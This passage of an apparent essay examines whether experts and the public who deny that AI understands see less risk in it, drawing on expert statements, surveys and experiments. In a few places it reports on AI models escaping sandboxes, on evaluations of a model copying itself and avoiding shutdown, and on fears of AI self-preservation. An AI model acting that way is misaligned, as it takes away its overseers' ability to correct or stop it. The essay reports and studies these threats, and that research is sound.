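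Patel kept the same definition after the new results. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says that models lack basic learning abilities, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". The best products of late 2026 have memory in the form of notes and past conversations, but by Patel's account they still don't learn on the job as a person would. Patel did change position on what that gap prevents. This is the right way to respond to an unexpected success, since the mathematics showed that extraordinary results don't require continual learning but gave no evidence that models have it.

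Others found the change too quick. The researcher Cindy Wu objected that an AI can only improve a measure that somebody has defined, and that most of the work is in defining measures a model can't cheat. Patel suggested several that would be hard to cheat, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. The researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Despite this scepticism, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

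The philosopher Toby Ord points to a different gap. He wrote that AI is starting to automate proof, but that there is "very little evidence" that it can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. That is a good reason not to rely on their absence for safety, but it doesn't refute Ord's claim about mathematics. Mathematicians valued new theories long before computers proved anything, so Ord did not invent the standard to exclude machines. But there is no agreed test for his claim. If an AI proposes a new field next year, people will disagree about whether it is profound unless someone decides beforehand who will judge and how.

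## Do experts who deny understanding see less risk?

In 2026 Patel's forecast moved by years while Patel's account of what models lack stayed the same, so one person's views on the two questions can come apart. If denying understanding generally made experts calmer, prominent experts should fall into two groups. Those who think that models understand would fear a catastrophe, and those who don't would not. In fact it is easy to find people for all four combinations:

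| | Sees a serious risk of catastrophe | Sees little such risk |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks that models understand | Geoffrey Hinton, Douglas Hofstadter | Andrew Ng, Blaise Agüera y Arcas |
| Thinks that they do not | Gary Marcus | Yann LeCun |

A sample of six famous people can't show how common each combination of views is. But they have explained their reasoning at length, so readers can check whether their views on AI understanding affect their views on its danger.

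### What changed Hinton's and Hofstadter's minds

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, and left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he had believed for years that neural networks were inferior to brains, and thought machines might need 50 years to outsmart people. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years.

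Hinton credited neural networks with something like understanding for decades before he became alarmed about AI, so his alarm did not come simply from deciding that chatbots understand. In 1986 he described a small network that learned who was related to whom in two invented families, one English and one Italian. Its inputs didn't specify nationality or generation, but it developed internal features for both and used them to fill in relationships it had not seen. He was cheerful about such work, and Wright (2026), who interviewed him in 1983, remembers an "ebullient advocate". Because he credited networks with understanding without being alarmed, Hinton arguably belonged in the same cell as Ng for much of his career.

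In 2023 he changed how he compared machines with brains. In a talk that MIT Sloan summarised, he said that models hold a thousand times as much knowledge as a person with far fewer connections, about a trillion against the brain's 100 trillion. That would mean a model stores 100,000 times as much per connection. These are rough guesses, but they suggested to him that machines might have a better way of learning. Copies of a model can also share what they learn. If a thousand copies are each trained on a different book, every copy can end up with the contents of all thousand, whereas people have to explain things to one another.

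Hinton also said that models were starting to reason with common sense. He told GPT-4 that his house had white, blue and yellow rooms, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room white in two years. It advised him to paint the blue rooms yellow, which is an odd solution but works. So his alarm came from beliefs about what machines can do, all of which are compatible with Searle's view of conscious meaning. Hinton disagrees with Searle, though, and has said more recently that he thinks advanced AI is already conscious. He seldom mentions this because it makes people less receptive to his warnings about safety.

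Hofstadter's change of mind is better evidence that the two beliefs are connected. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 nonsense questions. When asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. A year later he said in a podcast that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, that humans would soon be eclipsed, and that AI might become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He told the columnist David Brooks that AI now regularly did the kind of thinking he had considered the essence of intelligence, and asked how anyone could still say that it lacked understanding.

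Hofstadter's fear grew after AI showed a capability he had said it lacked, but he was already afraid when he still thought little of the programs. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former student, describes a 2014 meeting at Google where he told the engineers that he was terrified. He worried then that a shallow program might match human creativity and so make it seem trivial. A machine that composed well without understanding music would therefore have troubled him more than one that understood it.

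### The same denial, two views of danger

LeCun argues that worry is premature because current AI models lack understanding. In October 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that they do not understand how the world works and cannot plan or really reason. He said the debate about existential risk should wait until somebody has a design for a system that can learn as well as a cat.

He has another argument that doesn't depend on this one. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* quotes him as rejecting the idea that machines will dominate people just because they are smarter. His evidence is that the cleverest people are seldom in charge. He also expects engineers to build guardrails into any powerful system. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, a conversation from April 2023, he favoured regulating products but not research.

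LeCun's own research shows that machines' lack of understanding is not his main reason for calm. If it were his only reason, he ought to be alarmed by his own company's attempts to give machines a grasp of the world. Instead, he thinks that grasp would make them safer, and he expects them to bring a new renaissance. Their lack of understanding explains why he thinks the danger is not close, but not why he is optimistic about what comes later.

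Marcus agrees with LeCun that LLMs have no reliable picture of the world, but unlike LeCun, he thinks they are already dangerous. After Hinton left Google, Marcus wrote in *AI risks, short-term and long* that he and Hinton still differed on the technical details but agreed that there was serious risk, both soon and in the long run. His main concern that spring was that companies were giving unreliable systems to millions of people. Such systems don't have to be clever to be dangerous, and a better understanding of the world might even reduce the danger.

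Marcus signed the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause the development of more powerful models for six months. Hinton, who thought the models were more capable and feared them at least as much as Marcus did, called a pause "utterly unrealistic" (Fortune, 2023). So experts who agree that the risk is serious can still disagree about what to do.

Marcus's place in the table depends on what counts as a catastrophe, since he has told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. Bender is even harder to place. She denies that language models understand and regards talk of extinction as a distraction, but she warns of other harms, including surveillance, discrimination and labour exploitation. She belongs with LeCun if "severe risk" means extinction, but with Marcus if it means serious harm to many people.

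### Hinton and Ng agree about understanding

In June 2023, Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, wrote in *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023) that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Days earlier, Hinton, Bengio and others had signed a statement comparing that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Ng took bias, job losses and concentrated power seriously. He also said he would talk to people who disagreed with him, including Hinton.

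On 11 June, Ng posted on Twitter a short summary of his conversation with Hinton. They agreed that AI scientists should reach a consensus on risk, as climate scientists have on warming, because policymakers will otherwise pick whichever expert suits them. They also said that, as a step towards that consensus, researchers should settle the technical question of whether AI models understand the world. Ng wrote that both of them thought the models do. Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* reports Hinton's argument that people who call the models "just statistics" tend to imagine a program that counts how often words occur together. The models instead turn words into features and predict the next word from complicated interactions among those features, which Hinton counts as understanding.

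In August Ng told readers of his newsletter that there was no agreed scientific test of understanding, which made the question philosophical. But the Othello experiment had persuaded him that language models build models of the world, and he was comfortable saying that they understand it to some extent. He was treating understanding as having an inner model of the world, so he and Hinton seem to have meant nearly the same thing by the word.

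Ng and Hinton did not move closer together on risk, as they should have if disagreement about understanding were what kept experts apart. By October Ng was accusing large technology companies of stirring up fear of extinction to hold back competitors that give their models away. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported the accusation and Hinton's reply that he had left Google so he could speak about the threat.

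Hinton and Ng still disagreed in August 2026, when they shared a stage in Las Vegas with the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Hinton called the recent escapes from sandboxes "scary". Hinton also described a new kind of computer worm that looks for fresh security flaws as it spreads, whereas an ordinary worm exploits the same one every time. Ng acknowledged the security risks but objected to the story that AI is becoming a separate species that could take over the world. He said people have decades of accumulated context that AI lacks, and that he saw no plausible way for AI to catch up for many decades.

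That last argument depends on a capability Ng thinks models lack, and it resembles Patel's complaint about the video editor. Ng accepts that models understand, so someone who asked him only about understanding could easily miss this.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, is a clearer case of an expert who credits AI with understanding but dismisses its existential risk. In 2021 he argued that statistics amount to understanding in any testable sense, and in 2023 he and Peter Norvig wrote that artificial general intelligence had already arrived. That same year he and three co-authors called the existential risk from AI an illusion, partly because AI depends on people for power and hardware maintenance. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on whether AI understands anything.

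### What 327 language researchers thought in 2022

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked the same people about both AI understanding and AI catastrophe. NLP is natural language processing, the field that produced language models. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. They analysed the answers of 327 researchers who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They made up about 5 per cent of those who qualified. Americans were heavily over-represented, and more than a third of respondents had found the survey through Twitter.

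Michael and colleagues asked people whether some text-only model, given enough data and computing power, could understand natural language in a "non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51 per cent agreed. For a model that also had images or other data, 67 per cent did. The questions were about what some model could do, so a person could agree and still think that GPT-3 understood nothing. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use the word as they thought the field should, so one respondent could have meant having an inner model and another could have meant conscious meaning.

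Fifty-seven per cent of respondents agreed that recent work was a significant step towards AGI, and 58 per cent that understanding AGI and its risks should be a priority for the field. Only 36 per cent agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a milder wording. Others objected that an AI's "decisions" are really decisions by the people who build and use it.

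Michael and colleagues calculated rank correlations to see which opinions went together. A correlation of +1 means that ranking respondents by their agreement with either statement gives the same order, 0 means that there is no tendency either way, and −1 means that the order is reversed. Respondents who believed that text-only models could understand also tended to believe in progress towards AGI. The correlation was +0.42, the second strongest between statements from different parts of the survey.

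The link between understanding and catastrophe was weaker. It is not among the twenty strongest correlations, the last of which was 0.28, so it can't have been much stronger than that in either direction. The difference between the two groups could still be substantial. If people had simply answered yes or no, a correlation of 0.28 could mean that about 49 per cent of those who thought text models could understand considered a catastrophe plausible, compared with only 22 per cent of the rest. The correlation could equally have been negative, with those percentages reversed.

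Other results suggest that fear of catastrophe had different causes from belief in understanding. Women were less likely than men to agree that text-only models could understand (37 per cent against 58), but more likely than respondents as a whole to think a catastrophe plausible (46 per cent against 36). This is the opposite of what one would expect if doubters were generally calmer, although the women who feared a catastrophe may have been the ones who believed in understanding.

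Michael and colleagues also looked for sets of opinions that tended to vary together. In one set, belief that models can understand language went with confidence in larger models. Fear of catastrophe was in another set, along with the views that much of the field's research was dubious or on the wrong track and that its future effect on the world would not be good. No set explained much of the variation, and the second explained about 5 per cent. Among people who expected the field to do good overall, 32 per cent thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60 per cent of those who didn't. People's trust in the field may have mattered more to their view of the risk than whether they thought a model could understand language.

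The respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer. On understanding, their average guess was 49 per cent, almost exactly right. But they guessed that 47 per cent of the field believed that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in language processing, when only 17 per cent did. Sceptics about scale were a large majority, but many of them probably thought they were outnumbered.

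### Tools, agents and unfamiliar words

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from below 1 per cent (LeCun) to 99 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). To find out why they differ, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers. About one in ten of the people contacted replied.

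None of Field's nine statements mentions understanding. In response to the closest one, 37 per cent agreed that "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives". Those people also tended to say that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch a misbehaving AI off. The opposite group expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Field calls these the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views. The tool view resembles Searle's inference that machines without motives aren't dangerous, but somebody can hold it while thinking that models understand a great deal. One respondent wrote that current LLMs have "a broad understanding" but no motives or objectives of their own.

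Field's own explanation is that sceptics often don't know the arguments. Of the respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to Russell's point that a capable system will tend to keep itself running whatever its task. Among respondents who knew "scalable oversight" well (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

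The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. Field recruited most of the safety researchers from a safety fellowship, and they were both well informed and very worried.

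The survey included a small experiment in which Field randomly gave each person one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the changes were too small to rule out chance, and contrasting texts had similar effects. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it does suggest that reading a good argument for five minutes won't make a sceptic highly concerned about AI.

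### Sceptics who expect powerful machines

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk. The worried group, all experts, gave a median 20 per cent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with excellent track records, gave 0.12 per cent.

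The sceptics put the risk more than 150 times lower than the worried group did, although both groups expected AI to become similarly capable. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90 per cent, and the worried group 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Some sceptics said that a machine would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that people would keep supervising it for a long time.

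The organisers then asked both groups to suggest questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the worried group would be reassured if it was no. But the organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of twenty. Neither group changed its views much after weeks of discussion. They were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years, where the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would severely harm humanity and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement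 was about how quickly things would happen and how well societies would adapt.

Larger surveys show how common worry is among researchers but reveal little about its causes. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was 5 per cent when the question was about AI advances causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 10 per cent when it specified that this would happen because people could not control the AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Answers this inconsistent are a poor basis for measuring anything subtle.

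In 2024, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 researchers from a similar population how likely it was that any AI already had subjective experience. The median answer was 1 per cent. The two surveys questioned different people, but if both samples are roughly typical, many researchers must worry about AI without believing that present systems are conscious.

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers from several fields. They agreed most that intelligence requires generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, and only 29 per cent considered current language systems intelligent. The survey was about intelligence as a concept and a research goal, so it can't show how that doubt relates to views on danger. The same year, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence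 surveyed 475 people, most of them researchers. Of these, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. At least half of the respondents must therefore have both doubted that scaling would lead to AGI and preferred the more cautious goal.

### Why a correlation would not settle it

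Of these surveys, only the one by Michael and colleagues measured belief about understanding and fear of catastrophe in the same people, and it found at most a modest association. Even a strong association would not show that one belief caused the other.

A separate attitude could shape both whether people think AI understands and how much risk they see in it. People who distrust technology companies may doubt what those companies say about their models and also expect them to cause a disaster, which would make people who deny understanding look more worried. Deniers would look calmer if they thought all talk of AI was exaggerated, since they might then dismiss both understanding and danger. If a sample included both groups, the two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero, even if the argument about understanding had influenced many of the people in it.

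How people feel about AI's dangers could also affect whether they believe it understands. Turing suspected that people deny machine thought because the idea frightens them, and an expert who has publicly dismissed the danger has a reason to keep doubting that machines understand. A single survey can't show whether the doubt or the dismissal came first.

Researchers could test whether beliefs about understanding affect judgments of risk by giving the octopus argument or the Othello result to randomly chosen experts, then asking what AI will be able to do and how dangerous it is. Field's experiment used this kind of design, but its texts were about danger rather than understanding. Another approach is to question the same experts repeatedly and see which belief changes first. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that repeatedly asks several hundred experts for forecasts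 of AI's progress and effects. Adding a question about understanding, with the word defined, would take very little extra work.

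## Does the public's view of AI's mind affect how much it worries?

In surveys, between about a sixth and two thirds of Americans see at least a hint of conscious experience in AI, depending on the question. Most Americans also worry about AI, but the two have not clearly risen and fallen together. The few studies that connect them suggest that people rely on AI because they think it is intelligent, and feel uneasy when they think it has feelings or a will of its own.

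### Conscious, sentient or just clever

In an early study, *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) explained to 300 Americans what subjective experience is, then asked how capable ChatGPT was of having it, on a scale from 1 (clearly not) to 100 (clearly so). Two thirds chose a number above 1. The Live Science headline *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* overstates this result, because someone who chose 2 had almost ruled the idea out. People who used chatbots more often tended to give higher ratings, though they may have used them more because they already found them lifelike.

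The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, gets much lower figures by offering the answers "yes", "no" and "not sure". It defines sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18.8 per cent of American adults in 2023 said that some existing AI was sentient. In late 2024, 17 per cent of a representative sample of 1,099 said so, while 45 per cent said no and 38 per cent were not sure. Those who said yes or were not sure add up to 55 per cent, not far below Colombatto and Fleming's two thirds. The two surveys may therefore be consistent, with few people convinced that AI feels anything but many unwilling to rule it out.

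Survey answers depend on who is asked as well as on the question. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, asked the 2024 questions of another 1,510 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Only 11 per cent thought sentient AI existed, and 64 per cent said it did not. They were more than twice as likely as the representative sample to have had a conversation with an AI, so people who are more familiar with AI are not always more likely to think it has a mind. Psychologists recruit many of their participants from sites like this, which is a reason for caution about the experiments below.

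Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, who surveyed AI researchers in 2024, asked 838 members of the American public the same questions. The public was slightly more open to machine consciousness than the researchers were. According to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), the public's median estimate of the chance that an AI with subjective experience already existed was 5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent among researchers. For 2034, the estimates were 30 and 25 per cent.

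People credit AI with intelligence much more readily. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,110 Americans in July to compare AI with humans, 44 per cent said AI was better at questions requiring factual knowledge and 18 per cent said it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33 per cent thought AI was better and 28 per cent thought it was worse. Humans came out ahead only on creativity. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reported that 49 per cent of 500 chatbot users surveyed in 2025 thought the models were smarter than themselves. This confidence did not extend to moral judgement. In a separate YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 adults in spring 2026, 64 per cent had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions.

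None of these questions used the word "understand", and it is unclear what people would mean by it. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews in the United States and India, describes people who said chatbots "know", "understand" or "think" because they had no other words for how a chatbot arrives at an answer. Counting such remarks as beliefs about machine minds would often be a mistake.

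Nor have most people absorbed the idea behind the stochastic parrot. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, discusses a poll by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, on what AI does when it responds to a prompt:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| It guesses what words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
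| A person in the background writes each answer | 6% |

Regular users did no better, with 27 per cent choosing word prediction. The most popular answer was that a chatbot copies its answers from a database. People who believe this may think the chatbot understands nothing and still overestimate its reliability, because they have more reason to trust it than people who know that it composes its answers. Denying that AI understands therefore doesn't necessarily make people more careful.

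### The metaphors people choose

Direct questions may also miss what people think, because someone can treat a chatbot like a person but deny, when asked, that it is anything like one. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people for the best metaphor for how AI works. They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers from Americans on Prolific in twelve monthly rounds between May 2023 and August 2024.

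The commonest metaphors were a tool (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent) and a search engine (9 per cent), followed by an assistant and a robot. To decide whether a metaphor made AI sound human, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to estimate which pronoun could replace "AI" in the sentence, and calculated

log [ P("he" or "she") / P("it") ]

A metaphor that scores above 0 counts as human-like. "AI is a teacher" scores above 0 because "he is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". A similar automatic method scored how warm and how competent each metaphor made AI sound.

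Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent, as people became more likely to compare AI to a teacher or a friend and less likely to compare it to a computer. Average warmth rose by 41 per cent, but perceived competence fell by 8 per cent. The scores are rough. For example, one person wrote that AI was a computer predicting the next word, with no understanding, and the software scored this bleak description as warm.

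The metaphors also helped to predict how much people trusted AI. Age, sex, race and use of AI tools explained about 12 per cent of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to about 21 per cent. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. Since a thief is a person, comparing AI to a person doesn't by itself make it seem safe.

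### Has worry followed?

Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. It jumped to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, the first after ChatGPT's release, and was 50 per cent in 2025. In Gallup's surveys (Gallup, 2026), the share of Americans who thought that AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026.

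By the autumn of 2026, worry about AI was high on nearly every measure. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 per cent held this view, and that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

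Public worry about AI has not consistently risen with the tendency to see a mind in it. Belief that some AI is sentient hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, and human-like metaphors became more common, while Gallup's measure of harm was falling. Anthis and colleagues found that Americans saw more mind in AI and felt more threatened by it in 2023 than in 2021. But ChatGPT was released between those surveys and could have changed both beliefs without either affecting the other.

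If the public's beliefs about AI's mind and its worry about AI changed in parallel, that wouldn't prove that one affects the other. An effect could exist even without parallel trends, because opposite changes can cancel out in a national average. Average worry can also change for reasons unrelated to beliefs about AI's mind. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 per cent in April 2025 to 64 per cent in March 2026. People can have this worry without believing that AI understands anything, for example if they fear that chatbots will do their children's homework.

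In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 per cent of people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so, even though the Hugging Face break-in had happened only two months earlier. An argument that AI has no will of its own does not reassure someone whose main fear is a human criminal. Most people also have a fairly mundane picture of AI. Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults in February what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, and 29 per cent named chatbots, while only 8 per cent named robots or science fiction (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026).

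### Mind and threat in the same people

The Sentience Institute's 2024 data allow a closer comparison because every respondent rated both AI's mental capacities and the threat it poses. The representative sample rated AI's mental capacities higher on average than the Prolific sample did (45.6 against 40.6 out of 100) and felt slightly more threatened (4.72 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale). One would expect this pattern if convincing people that AI has less of a mind made them worry less.

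This is weak evidence, though, because comparing two groups gives in effect only two data points, and almost any other difference between the groups could account for the result. They differed in education, income, politics and religion, and Pauketat and colleagues could not explain most of the gaps with anything they had measured.

A study of trust is more informative because it separates beliefs about whether an LLM can feel from beliefs about whether it can think. For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 people to rate an LLM's capacity for consciousness and many other mental states. The participants then answered questions, saw the LLM's advice and could change their answers. People who thought the LLM more intelligent took its advice more often, but people who thought it more conscious did not.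 Those who credited it with more capacities related to experience, such as emotions, took its advice slightly less.

This matters for Weizenbaum's argument about misplaced trust, which he made after seeing how people responded to ELIZA. If people follow a chatbot's advice because they think it is clever, telling them that it feels nothing is unlikely to make them more careful, and could make them less careful. To reduce their reliance on it, a critic would have to convince them that it is often wrong. But these findings are also correlations, and people who already trust machines may rate them as more intelligent for that reason.

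The cues that make a chatbot seem conscious also differ from those that make it seem clever. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reviews research in which people saw more consciousness in a chatbot's text when it included emotional language or remarks such as "I might be wrong". In a 2025 study of 123 people by Bongsu Kang and colleagues, people saw less consciousness in passages that concentrated on knowledge. A company could therefore make a product seem less like a person by removing its emotional language, without making its answers less persuasive.

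### Changing the description

The most direct test of whether a description matters is to keep the machine the same and change what people hear about it. Several experiments have done this, some measuring unease and others trust.

Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2012) described a supercomputer to a few dozen people. Some read that it could feel, some that it could plan and act, and the rest that it was simply very powerful. Those who read that it could feel found it the most unnerving. Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler (2017) had 92 people watch the same sympathetic conversation between two characters in virtual reality. They told some viewers that humans controlled the characters and others that a computer did, and they described the conversation as either scripted or spontaneous. The characters seemed eeriest to the people who believed that a computer was making up the conversation by itself.

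Jakub Złotowski and colleagues (2017) came closer to measuring fear that AI is dangerous. They showed people a video of robots and told some of them that the robots could refuse human commands. Those who were told this saw the robots as a greater threat to jobs, safety and human identity than viewers who thought the robots always obeyed. They were also more opposed to research on robots.

The three experiments make it plausible that people fear a machine less when they believe it is scripted, obedient and without feelings than when they believe the same machine has a will of its own. But the description in Złotowski's experiment concerned the robots' ability to refuse commands, which is a real safety problem whether or not a robot has a mind. Gray and Wegner's description was about feeling, and it changed how creepy the computer seemed, but people can find a machine creepy without expecting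 it to kill anyone. None of the three experiments measured how likely participants thought a catastrophe was, and all of them were done before ChatGPT, when few people had talked to a machine like the ones described.

The experiments on trust are more recent and less consistent. Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024), including Bender, tested whether human-like language makes people trust AI too much. They invented several AI products and described each in two ways, once in words that suit a thinking agent and once in plain technical terms. Each of 954 people saw one kind of description and chose which of two products they would trust more. The human-like wording made no difference overall. The product's purpose and the stakes if it failed seemed to matter more. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the choice between "word predictor" and "thinking agent", and it counts against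 the idea that changing the vocabulary alone will protect people. But participants only read about products that did not exist, so they had no chance to rely on a wrong answer.

Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 310 participants talk to a mental health chatbot after telling them that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Everyone talked to the same kind of program, but people who expected it to care found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective than the others did. The description with no motives is close to what Seth or Lewis would say about AI, and 79 per cent of those who heard it still regarded the chatbot as neutral afterwards. Only 44 per cent of those told that it was manipulative believed so by the end, which shows that people do not always accept what an experimenter tells them about a machine they can talk to.

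Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) gave 2,165 Americans information from a chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system". People judged the information more accurate and less risky to act on when the chatbot said "I", but only for one of the topics tested. Giving the chatbot a voice had a more general effect, making people see it as more human and rate its information as more accurate.

In an experiment by Pranav Khadpe and colleagues (2020), 260 people planned a trip with a chat assistant after reading a comparison that made it sound highly competent or not very competent, such as to a trained professional or a toddler. The assistant was secretly a person, and performed about equally well in every condition. People who had expected little from it rated it more highly and were keener to go on using it, presumably because it exceeded their expectations. If this also happens with real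 chatbots, someone who hears that AI is only a parrot and then gets a good answer from it might be more impressed than someone who never heard the argument.

Descriptions of AI as lacking feeling or independence seem to lower people's unease, at least about imaginary machines. Their effect on trust is small, limited to certain uses or in an unexpected direction. A critic who told the public that AI has no mind might therefore make it less frightening without making people more careful with its advice. But this conclusion combines results from different experiments, with different machines and different people. Supporting it would take a single experiment that measured both unease and trust.

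The effect of any description may also not last once people start using the machine. Macrine cites a systematic review of studies in which users kept attributing beliefs and goals to systems they agreed had none. If the conversation itself creates that impression, each fluent reply may weaken the effect of a paragraph read beforehand.

### Do doomsday stories distract people?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a much larger study of AI and public worry. They tested the complaint, made by critics such as Bender, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three online experiments. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and some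 about its benefits.

The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more in any case. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems.

This is good evidence against the complaint that raising one fear lowers another, at least for short-term reactions to headlines. But Hoes and Gilardi didn't test the nearly opposite claim, that denying AI's understanding makes people ignore its danger. Their headlines contained no argument about whether AI understands. We also can't settle that claim by reversing their result, because a frightening headline might raise concern even if a soothing one does nothing to reduce it.

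The result still shows that a few headlines are enough to change how much people worry about catastrophe, so an experiment on arguments about understanding has a reasonable chance of detecting an effect. It also weakens the case for using "AI doesn't understand" to turn attention back to discrimination or fraud, because if people don't have a fixed amount of worry, calming them about one danger may not make them more alert to another.

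### The vote in Toronto

One audience voted on AI risk before and after hearing prominent sceptics. At a Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The sceptics gained about four percentage points and so won under the rules, but a clear majority still supported the motion, according to Global Nerdy.

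The fall in support is too small and too uncertain to measure how far sceptics can calm an audience. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so people had to vote by email, which some may not have bothered to do. Suppose 1,000 people voted at first and 670 of them supported the motion. If 108 of those supporters didn't vote again, and everyone else voted as before, support would fall from 67 to 63 per cent without anyone changing their mind.

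Even if everyone had voted both before and after the debate, the vote couldn't have isolated the effect of the argument about understanding. LeCun and Mitchell also argued that people would be able to control AI and that the danger was speculative, while Bengio and Tegmark argued the other side. People who buy tickets to a debate about extinction are also hardly typical of the public. The vote does suggest that most worried people stay worried after hearing two eloquent sceptics, even though 92 per cent of the audience had said beforehand that they might change their minds.

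### An experiment that would settle more

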